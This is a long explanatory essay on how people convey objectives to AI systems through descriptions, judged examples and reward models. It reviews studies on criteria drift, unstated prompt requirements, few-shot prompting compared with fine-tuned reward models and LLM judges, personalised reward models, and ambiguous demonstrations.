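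Another of the paper's experiments helps to estimate how much of the loss remains. In it, EARS learned from 2,000 slightly noisy judgements generated by the true reward, without a description. For lockdowns with the early-tightening penalty, the coefficient was 0.73, compared with 0.32 when the model judged pairs from the text and −0.14 when it wrote the reward. The gap between 0.32 and 0.73 is roughly what the description omits or the model misreads. For insulin and health risks, judgements from the true reward gave 0.74, no better than the 0.84 from the text. So little seems to have been missing there, even though the description left out the formula for risk. Presumably the model already had information about which blood sugar levels are dangerous and used it to compare outcomes.

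However, the comparison changes more than how the weights are set, because EARS also chooses its features through a long conversation. When the researchers skipped that stage and used the simulator's raw variables, the coefficients for the two insulin objectives fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Some of the apparent benefit of judging pairs may therefore come from better features.

People have trouble choosing the numbers too. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. The weights had to match the preferences of an expert who cared mainly about touching down on the target pad. All eleven could watch 15 pairs of clips and see which landing the expert preferred and the total reward their current weights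 gave each landing. Six also saw the coefficient after every change.

Agents trained on the weights of those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups are tiny, and the 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which fits one person whose agents nearly always succeeded and four whose agents nearly always failed. Still, these were specialists who could see what the expert wanted, and most of those without the score apparently couldn't express it in eight numbers.

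### Criteria that change during judging

Better translation can't recover a criterion that the writer hasn't formed yet. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models as they set up automatic checks for the tweet task. The participants could grade outputs as good or bad and write or edit the criteria behind the checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also learned what their criteria were by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

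It took two forms, each of which appeared in five of the nine participants. One was wanting to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the other was reinterpreting an existing criterion. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which even one extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns, which moved a threshold, in the terms of the table above. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure about the hashtags.

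Grading some outputs before writing criteria helped, but it didn't end the drift. Both participants who began that way found it useful, and one said it revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another participant, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. Those who had graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more, and some participants went back to change earlier grades. One participant admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with previous marks, so consistent grades don't prove that the standard behind them is settled.

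Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fix all the criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would change this. A study of nine people, who had at most 40 minutes each, is thin evidence for so strong a claim. The researchers also draw an analogy to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more student work, and to judges who know obscenity when they see it. The weaker claim, that a first draft will omit things its writer cares about, seems safe.

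A person's criteria can drift because she notices a new kind of error and so learns something about her objective. But if she loosens a requirement from "all" to "most" after reading a hundred mediocre outputs, she may have adjusted her standard to what the model can do. If she then writes "most" into the description, a better model will be judged by a standard she lowered only because the old model was weak.

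### What the model fills in

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often a model does what people would have asked for when a description leaves a point out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all 20.

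In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Models were worst at guessing these conditional requirements, which closely resemble exceptions, and exceptions are what a writer is most likely to forget.

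Writers also specify things the model would have done anyway. Without being told, the models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When the researchers compared versions of the same model, 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements lost more than 20 per cent in accuracy after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update in 2024 made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. A person could therefore find a gap in August in the same description that seemed complete in May.

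Stating every requirement can make a model follow each one less reliably. In the study, as prompts grew to include up to 19 requirements, average accuracy fell by as much as 19 per cent. It worked better to have a program choose which requirements to state and leave out those the model already met. The two programs tested improved results by 4.8 per cent on average, and the one that chose what to leave out also made prompts 43 per cent shorter. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones can probably guess more unstated requirements and follow longer lists, but a new version can still come with new defaults.

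### Asking for the cases that divide two readings

A writer can look for gaps in her description before they cause trouble by having a model invent cases where two readings of it give different results, then judging those cases herself. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* applied a similar idea to reward models. Its algorithm generates hypothetical behaviour for the user to label, so she can mark an action as dangerous without any agent having to perform it.

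Take the draft definition of a personal attack as "a comment that insults or threatens another commenter". The test could go like this.

1. **Ask for rival readings.** Give the model the description and ask for two interpretations that a reasonable person could hold, with a comment on which they differ. Ask separately about thresholds, weights, exceptions and the senses of words, because a general request may produce only the obvious ambiguities.
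2. **Keep each case simple.** "The journalist who wrote this is an idiot" tests whether "commenter" includes the author of the article. If the same comment were also a joke between friends, a verdict on it wouldn't show which point had decided the matter.
3. **Check that the readings really differ.** Put each interpretation in a prompt of its own and run both on the comment. If they return the same answer, drop the case.
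4. **Judge the remaining cases** before looking at which interpretation gives which answer.
5. **Run the original description on them.** Where the model already agrees with you, leave the text alone. Where it doesn't, add a sentence. Keep all the cases, and run them again whenever the model changes.

Step 3 is a rough version of how EARS chooses its pairs. In the lockdown example, suppose the official's weight could be anything from 0.5 to 1 infection per day. The strict policy's lead over the loose one runs from +10 to −10 across that range, so her answer depends on her weight and the question is worth asking. If she prefers the strict policy, her weight can't be above 0.75. If the lead instead ran from +1 to +10,000, her answer would reveal nothing about her weight, because the strict policy would win under every weight still possible.

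The test can only find readings that the model generates. A model that treats hostility as rudeness won't generate a question about polite threats. A second model may help, and a batch of real comments should too, because the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found their missing criteria in actual outputs. Invented cases can also be too strange to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill had no person label their imagined outcomes, so they leave open whether people can reason about outcomes that could never happen.

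The writer will be unable to decide some cases. It is safer to have the model send these to a person, as ROOST and OpenAI advise, than to pick an answer to make the description complete, because the model would apply that answer as firmly as the rulings she is sure of.

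## A few prompted examples compared with a trained reward model

A writer who has judged some borderline cases to test her description can reuse them. She can put a few in the prompt as few-shot examples, or she can label more and train a reward model. Kwon and colleagues report that, on a negotiation task, a model trained on labels needed on the order of hundreds more judged cases to label as accurately as GPT-3 did with three. This result doesn't by itself show that prompting is the better choice, because the two learners differed in much more than the number of cases they received.

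### Ten bare examples, or one with a reason

In their first experiment, the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 and the small neural network did about equally well when given the same ten judged splits. The network's score may be inflated, because the researchers kept whichever version scored best on the 50 offers used for testing.

If the network's only training example is an offer labelled "yes", it can fit that data perfectly by answering "yes" to everything. GPT-3 received the same offer with a short explanation and stayed accurate. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 per cent on average, and agent accuracy by 28.8 per cent. Labelling accuracy in this game averaged 0.91 overall for GPT-3 and 0.67 for the network, so a loss of that size would eliminate GPT-3's lead.

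We learn little from the simulated user who refuses everything except an equal split, since both learners were always right about her. Presumably, random splits are almost never exactly equal, so a learner that always rejects is correct.

### Four negotiating styles

The second experiment used Deal or No Deal, in which a learner has to judge a whole negotiation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items and can earn up to ten points, but neither earns anything if they fail to agree. They bargain for up to 100 steps through coded moves such as "propose" and "agree".

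The researchers trained Alice to negotiate in one of four styles against a fixed Bob. They wrote a formula for each style to check the results, but did not give them to GPT-3.

| Style | What the formula required of Alice | How agents trained with GPT-3's rewards behaved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 99 per cent of her moves in a negotiation were unique |
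| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 52 per cent were unique |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | She got 2.92 more |
| Push-Over | Gets fewer points than Bob | She got 2.95 fewer |

Each prompt contained three negotiations, each followed by the question of whether Alice had negotiated in the named style, a yes or no answer, and a short explanation. The baseline was again a small network with a component for reading sequences. It trained on the same three negotiations in coded form, with the answers but not the explanations.

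| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with three explained examples | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Small network trained on the same three | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The true formula | – | 0.84 |

Even agents trained on the true formula were right only 84 per cent of the time. For the Competitive style, these agents ended more negotiations without a deal, in which case Alice can't have more points than Bob. The agents trained with GPT-3 were therefore close to the best that this training procedure achieved.

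The "hundreds" figure comes from a follow-up in which the researchers gave the network more and more labelled negotiations, with equal numbers of each answer. They compared only labelling accuracy, so they didn't measure how many labels the network would have needed to train equally good agents.

### A scorer that almost always answers "no"

For the Versatile style, GPT-3 and the network had similar labelling accuracy, but the agents trained on GPT-3's labels were much better. The network labelled 96 per cent of the negotiations "no" on average, which was often correct because about 70 per cent of them weren't versatile.

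Suppose Alice plays 1,000 negotiations, of which 300 are versatile, and the network's 40 "yes" answers fall at random. About 12 of them go to versatile negotiations and 28 to others. The network is right about 684 times out of 1,000, yet it rewards only about 12 of the 300 versatile negotiations. Most of its rewards are for the wrong behaviour, so the agent has almost no way to discover what the user wants. GPT-3 presumably made different mistakes and recognised far more of the versatile negotiations.

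Anyone checking a scorer should therefore calculate its accuracy separately for the cases she approves of and the cases she doesn't. In this example, the two figures are 4 per cent and 96 per cent, which average to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

### Different wording, a smaller model and real users

Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the Stubborn style, one part at a time.

| Prompt | Average labelling accuracy |
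|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| Different three negotiations | 0.93 |
| A synonym for the style: "headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" | 0.91 |
| Different explanations, or none | 0.79 |
| (Small network, for comparison) | 0.58 |

Every variant beat the network. The explanations mattered most, but the 0.79 averages two other plausible sets of explanations with a version that had none, so it doesn't separate the effect of a worse explanation from the effect of leaving it out.

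The researchers also replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, an older model with about a hundredth as many parameters. Averaged over the styles, GPT-2's labels were about 24 points more accurate than the network's, but the agents trained on them did 2.7 points worse. Training better agents than the network did therefore depended on using a larger language model.

A pilot study with ten people tested objectives that had no formula. Each person chose or invented a negotiating style, such as Polite, Considerate, Ambitious or Stubborn. They then picked three of ten sample negotiations, including at least one good and one bad example, and gave a yes or no and a short reason for each. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same examples with every yes and no reversed. Users rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72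 and the second 1.56.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 used the labels, because reversing them changed how the agents behaved. It is weaker evidence that the agents followed the chosen style well, because opposite agents are about the easiest pair to tell apart. An agent that had learned only to demand more would look stubborn next to one that gives in. Users never rated an agent trained on the style's name alone, or one trained with a reward model.

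### What the network didn't get

GPT-3 had two kinds of information that the network lacked. The first was the explanations, but they can't account for the whole gap, since GPT-3 still outperformed the network in the Stubborn test without them.

The second was the name of the style. Every question in the prompt asked whether Alice was, say, stubborn, a one-word description of the objective. The researchers swapped the word for synonyms but never for a meaningless code, and their formulas are close to the words' ordinary meanings. GPT-3 also averaged 0.93 across sets of examples that included three "yes" cases or three "no" cases, which give little information about where the boundary lies. Since the same paper's matrix games show that a name alone can produce fairly accurate labels, the word "stubborn", rather than the examples, may account for part of the saving in labels.

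The two learners also had different priors. GPT-3 had already learned what a proposal was, whereas the network had to learn this from three coded negotiations. Kwon and colleagues point out that the coded input made the network's task easier. The network didn't have to process natural language, but it also had no prior training on what any of the codes meant.

A fairer comparison would have been with a language model fine-tuned on the same three negotiations, and other work suggests that it could have done well. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning small language models with the same examples. Fine-tuning consistently did better, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. The gap may reflect small models' trouble with prompts more than the strength of fine-tuning, which would be consistent with the poor performance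 of GPT-2's agents.

The labels were also yes-or-no answers, whereas many reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. This probably hurt the network most in the Versatile case. If Alice repeats one proposal in the first negotiation and eight in the second, both get a "no", and the network can't learn from those labels that the first was closer to what the user wanted, as it could from a comparison of the two.

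The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about hundreds of labels. Three explained examples and a well-chosen word were enough for a large language model to train good agents, for styles that people commonly have words for. The same three examples were useless to a network that started with no knowledge of language. The experiment didn't test whether they would also be useless to a *pretrained* reward model.

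### When the trained model also knows language

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, compared models that had all been pretrained. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on increasing numbers of labels until these matched larger models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, that had only a prompt with a few examples.

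They report two break-even points for each task. At the first, the fine-tuned model is better on average over repeated runs. At the second, its average minus one standard deviation is above the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation, so a bad training run is unlikely to reverse the result.

| Task | Classes | Labels to win on average | Labels to win reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a request (SNIPS) | 7 | 50 | never |
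| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 250 | 600 |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 4 | 300 | 800 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2 | 375 | 700 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 2 | 500 | never |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 5,000 | never |
| Is the review positive? (SST2) | 2 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

"Never" means that the full dataset wasn't enough. The figure of 100 labels in the paper's title is an average over several kinds of comparison. Against few-shot prompting, the median of the eight figures is about 340 labels.

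So "hundreds of labels" isn't absurd even for a trained model that was already pretrained on language, and tasks with a yes-or-no answer, like most filters, needed the most labels. These numbers may still overstate what a vague objective needs. People broadly agree on what a positive review is, so a large model can do well at that task with little help. A person's private sense of "hostile" gives the prompted model less of an advantage, so a trained model might match it with fewer labels. Pecher and colleagues also warn that the larger models' pretraining data may have included some of these datasets, which would raise the break-even points.

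They found a method that needs fewer labels than fine-tuning a small model. When they trained the larger models on just ten labels for the task, the models performed nearly as well as they did when trained on the full dataset. The main choice is therefore whether to use ten judged cases in a prompt, for training, or for both.

### Modern judges with the same number of labels

Since 2025 several teams have compared prompted and trained versions of the same model. Most of this work is about LLM judges, language models that read two answers to a question and choose the better one. A prompted judge's choice serves as a reward in the form of a comparison.

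Training doesn't always help when labels are few. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four judges and 17 datasets of answer pairs with known preferences. They fine-tuned each judge on 256 labels per dataset and, separately, on the full training set, which was three quarters of about 50,000 pairs. They also tried reweighting, which leaves the judge unchanged.

| Judge | Not trained | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels |
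|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% |

With 256 labels per dataset, fine-tuning scored two points higher on the smallest judge and the same or lower on the others. With all the labels, it scored clearly higher on three judges and slightly higher on the fourth.

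Reweighting works by splitting the judgement in two. The judge first says which answer has more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or correctness. A logistic regression then learns from the labels how much each attribute counts:

P(first answer is better) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here each *d* records how the answers compare on one attribute, each *w* is a learned weight, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The labels are needed only to learn the weights. In the lockdown example, this would be like asking the official how much a day of lockdown matters without having to teach the model what a lockdown is.

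This division seems sensible because judges mostly disagree about weights. When two judges in the study preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including 66 per cent on whether the final answer was correct, so weights don't explain all of the disagreement. Reweighting also takes a lot of compute. The study asked about every attribute with the answers in both orders, which took 174 model calls per pair. With only 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges did slightly worse than with none.

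Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, also kept the model fixed, but trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's internal activations. Across six judges and four benchmarks, with 256 human labels available to each method, the judges' plain verdicts were right 56.8 per cent of the time. Telling the judge in the prompt to ignore the length and position of the answers raised this to 61.7 per cent, and the probe reached 68.2 per cent.

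Nearly all of the probe's lead came from benchmarks where an answer's length predicts the label. On one benchmark, whose designers made the worse answer look better, the small probe scored 75.8 per cent across a larger panel of judges, but a classifier given only the answers' lengths scored 80 per cent. Part of what the probe learned there was probably a quirk of the benchmark. A more detailed probe, which used more of the activations, still scored 68.6 per cent after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, compared with about 51 per cent when they shuffled the labels. So the judges did contain information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

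Their results for fine-tuning depended on the method. When they retrained every parameter of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 65.9 per cent, while the probe scored 75.3 per cent after training on the same labels. Most of the drop was on a safety benchmark, and they say they used a standard recipe without tuning it. In a separate comparison they used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The judges started at 55.0 per cent, and the probe raised them to 63.4 and LoRA to 72.4. Fine-tuning therefore beat both the prompt and the probe when the method suited the number of labels.

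The researchers also tested whether better labels led to better trained models, the counterpart of agent accuracy. On the benchmark with misleading answers, a small language model trained on the judge's verdicts was right 46.3 per cent of the time. The same model scored 78.7 per cent when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5 per cent when trained on human labels. The test set had only 80 pairs, and on a less misleading benchmark the gain from the probe's labels was between one and three points.

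The two studies compare trained models with untrained judges that were asked for a verdict without any examples in the prompt. A handful of well-explained examples might have narrowed the gap.

### One person's comparisons, in the prompt or in the weights

Work on personalised reward models comes closer to Kwon and colleagues' question. A personalised reward model is meant to predict what one user will prefer from a few comparisons that user has made. The comparisons can be put in the prompt or used to adjust the model's weights.

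Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested both methods with the same histories and found that putting comparisons in the prompt often fails. When they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a user's past comparisons, which should describe someone with the opposite taste, the models kept about 86 per cent of their originally correct predictions. The models did use the history, since including it made them far more accurate on their training data. But they had apparently learned to use the content of past questions and answers without using which answer the person had preferred.

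Their alternative is to change a few of the model's weights after each comparison:

*W*ₙₑᵥ = *W*ₒₗ𝒹 + η*v*(*k*⁺ − *k*⁻)ᵀ

The vectors *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, *v* points in a direction that raises the reward, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels swaps *k*⁺ and *k*⁻, which reverses the change. In the swapping test, 78 per cent of this method's predictions changed.

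| How the reward model uses the person's history (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning for each user (MRM) | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' weight update | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

On these three benchmarks of simulated users, putting comparisons in the prompt was only two to four points better than giving no history. The weight update beat it on all three, and existing fine-tuning beat it on two. But these models have only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. GPT-3, which has many times more, responded strongly to reversed labels in Kwon and colleagues' pilot, where the labels came with written reasons. Together, the two results suggest that a small model needs its weights changed, while a large one may need only the prompt. No experiment here compares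 the two methods on a large model using the same person's labels.

Real users are harder to predict. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used comparisons from people who had rated chatbots on two platforms, with a median of 7 pairs per person on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. They kept the pairs on which language model judges disagreed most, so knowing what people generally prefer helped less than usual. Without personal information in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 56.7 per cent of the choices on Chatbot Arena and 54.4 per cent on PRISM. Adding a selection of the person's own comparisons to the prompt raised accuracy to 62.0 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 57.8 per cent on PRISM.

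Reward models trained on comparisons did better, at 68 to 71 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 62 to 64 per cent on PRISM. Even a trained 3-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 70-billion one. The comparison isn't matched, because the trained models had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, nearly all made by other people, and had no information about whose choice they were predicting. Their success shows that chatbot users share many preferences. Such a model would be little help to someone with an unusual idea of a versatile negotiator, because no pool of other people's labels exists for that idea.

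The gain from each added label is more relevant to such a person. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional comparison from the user in the prompt, up to the 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested. Five comparisons were enough to beat the impersonal prompt.

A trained model can also work with few labels from one person if it has already learned how people tend to differ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) first learned a set of reward features from synthetic data, so a new user's comparisons only had to determine how much each feature mattered to them. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons for this purpose. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is a harder test than the negotiation pilot's, because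 the personalised answers were compared with good general answers rather than deliberately opposite ones. The volunteers didn't compare them with answers from a few-shot prompt.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) trains reward models in the general skill of judging in a person's style from one or a few samples. A 7-billion-parameter version performs nearly as well as a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The training happens once, so a new user supplies no more than she would put in a prompt.

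The swapping test takes little effort for anyone already using few-shot examples. They score a batch of cases with the original labels and again with every label reversed, leaving the explanations out of both runs because they would contradict the reversed labels. If few verdicts change, the model is relying on the description and its own prior, and the person's judgements have very little effect.

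## Choosing examples that rule out the wrong objective

A model that relies fully on a person's labels can still learn the wrong objective, because a few examples usually fit several rules. Suppose a user wants a "versatile" negotiator, meaning one who never makes the same proposal twice, and judges the first three negotiations below.

| Negotiation | Never repeats a proposal | Reaches agreement | Makes at least three offers | Her label |
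|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four different offers, then a deal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The same offer twice, no deal | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Three different offers, then a deal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Four offers, two of them the same, then a deal | no | yes | yes | no |

All three rules reproduce her first three labels, and ten more negotiations like those would not eliminate any of them. The fourth negotiation separates her rule from the other two, and her "no" eliminates both. A "yes" would have eliminated only the first rule, and she would have needed another case. If half the rules on a list give "yes" for a case and half give "no", either answer eliminates half the list, and no case is guaranteed to eliminate more. She therefore needs at least three labels to be sure of singling out one rule among eight.

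The table tests only the rules someone thought to list. If the two identical offers in the fourth negotiation came one after the other, the rule "never makes the same offer twice in a row" also fits all four labels.

Random examples separate rules more slowly than well-chosen ones. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) calls an example set ambiguous if a rival rule agrees with the intended one on every example but disagrees on the new case. If two rules agree on 90 per cent of negotiations, the chance that ten random examples fit both is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With forty examples, it is about 1.5 per cent. The chance that any of several rivals survives is at most the sum of their individual chances, so for five such rivals and forty examples it is at most about 7 per cent. A single well-chosen example can rule out all five if each of them disagrees with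 the intended rule on it.

### Early tests with ambiguous prompts

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each example sentence had two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon", but only one determined whether the correct label was X or Y. The people and models saw two labelled sentences in which either feature could explain the labels, then labelled a third for which the two features gave different answers. The instruction either named the deciding feature or replaced its name with "category withheld".

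Without the feature's name, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, except that people were always right when the deciding feature was a negation word like "not". This is apparently because people notice negation first, a preference the models didn't show. With the feature named, people were almost always right, and OpenAI's two largest models trained on human feedback came close. The other models did poorly, including some of about the same size without that training.

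In a second experiment, the instruction stayed uninformative and the number of labelled sentences grew to twenty. The two features varied independently, so after ten sentences the chance that both rules still fit was 1 in 512. The best model beat the human participants, but every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner, making mistakes even after the examples had ruled out the wrong rule.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical case, having a model write commands to create online storage for named people. Both examples happened to have Japanese names and a server in Japan. For other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese server and sometimes chose a different region, most often for White American names. After one more example with a name of a given national origin, the model was almost always right about other names of that origin.

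In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule a model follows when its examples fit two. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, all the positive reviews might be about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. They tested the models on 1,200 cases where the features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

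The plain version and the version trained to follow instructions both relied much more on sentiment than on features like length or final punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, the plain version tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. For toxic comments, neither version had a clear tendency to use toxicity over features such as the gender, race or religion mentioned, or the reverse. So if every hostile example given to a comment filter happens to mention women, the model may learn to flag comments about women.

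The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. The figures below show how often the models used it, averaged over all tasks. A figure of 50 per cent means no preference.

| Prompt | Plain GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen ambiguous examples | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
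| An explanation with every example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced by separating ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Logically, one separating example is enough to exclude the wrong feature, but eight brought the instruction-trained model only to about an even split between the right and wrong features. Explanations worked better for this model, presumably because each stated the rule, as in "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." It was also harder to increase the use of some features than others. In one task, better label words raised the use of genre from 29 to 96 per cent but slightly lowered the use of length.

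### The same problem in newer models

Those models are years out of date, but ambiguous examples still cause errors. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model pairs such as a country and its sport, then asked for the sport of another country. They drew the pairs from one of two pools of ten, the first containing pairs that fit several plausible rules and the second containing pairs that pointed more clearly to one.

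| Number of examples | Ambiguous pairs | Identifying pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 27% | 54% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% |

Two identifying pairs did better than eight ambiguous ones. In a similar task that matched companies with people, identifying pairs did about 20 points better than ambiguous ones, regardless of how many were used.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a starker result. Its ambiguous prompts had examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "choose the first number" and "choose the even number". With these prompts, the model's accuracy at choosing the even number on new lists was 0 per cent. It was 94 per cent when the examples included cases like [3, 4] → 4, which rule out "choose the first number". Someone who had even numbers in mind could easily have written the ambiguous prompt without noticing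 the other rule.

Both experiments have a correct answer fixed in advance. They show that separating examples make a difference for current models, but not how well such examples convey a person's taste.

### Whether models use the labels at all

Choosing examples carefully helps only if models use their labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

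The result is weaker evidence against learning from examples than it seems. On a standard task like sentiment, a model can get the right answer from its prior once it recognises the task. Random labels also follow no rule, so the model has nothing to learn from them. The swapping test, which reverses every label, is more informative because it gives the model a clear rule that contradicts its prior.

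Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, recounts that Wei and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt reversed labels but smaller ones couldn't. His own experiments used models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples, and gave the reversed answer 52.6 per cent of the time when given eight reversed ones. A single reversed example lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by only five to ten points, so adding reversed examples increased their effect, but eight weren't enough to establish the new rule.

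The test was also harder than it needed to be, because the instruction still asked for ordinary sentiment. A model that stuck to the instruction wasn't obviously wrong. (The paper's headline result, that models "override" the usual meaning exactly 0 per cent of the time, isn't evidence of anything. It counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and on a two-label task there can't be any.)

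More examples seem to help. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed sentiment labels but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that sixteen examples brought the probability of the correct answer close to 1 when models identified colours, even where their training had led them to make mistakes. These examples were labelled correctly, so the models had to set aside an expectation about the picture but not the meaning of a word.

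I think the objection is wrong as a general claim, but the risk is real for unusual objectives. Suppose a person allows swearing between friends but wants to remove polite suggestions that someone should leave the forum. Her labels match the ordinary meaning of "hostile" on most comments, so a model could ignore them and still score well on a random test. Only the few labels that contradict the model's prior show what is unusual about her objective, and the model is most likely to override those labels.

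She should put the unusual part in the description too, so that the instruction and the labels agree. She can also label the examples "remove" and "keep" instead of "hostile" and "friendly", so the model doesn't have to label a polite sentence hostile. None of these studies tested that change, but Si and colleagues found that label words influence a model. Meaningless codes are probably a worse choice, because they lowered accuracy in Halterman and Keith's experiments.

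### Near misses

The fourth negotiation in the opening table is a near miss. It resembles the first negotiation, which the user approved of, but fails because of one repeated offer. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces the idea of near misses to Patrick Winston's work in 1970 and finds that, during training, plausible wrong answers teach a model more than irrelevant ones do. *EdgeLM* (2026) argues for including near misses in prompts, because if all the examples most similar to a new case have the same label, they don't show which small difference would change that label.

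Results from prompting are mixed. Chaturvedi (2025), in *MarginSel*, reports that predictions improved when the prompt included examples near the boundary between labels. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, found the opposite when Claude Sonnet 5 predicted which credit card clients would default. Twelve random examples, six of each label, gave an F1 of 0.50, while the twelve nearest the boundary gave 0.44. Choosing the most typical cases gave 0.47.

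This is weak evidence against using near misses to convey a vague objective. It comes from one dataset with one draw of examples, and the labels record whether clients defaulted. For borderline clients that is partly luck, so those examples may teach the model noise. When a person judges a borderline comment, her judgment is the objective. But if she would judge the same comment differently next week, her label is noisy too, and the comment doesn't belong in the prompt.

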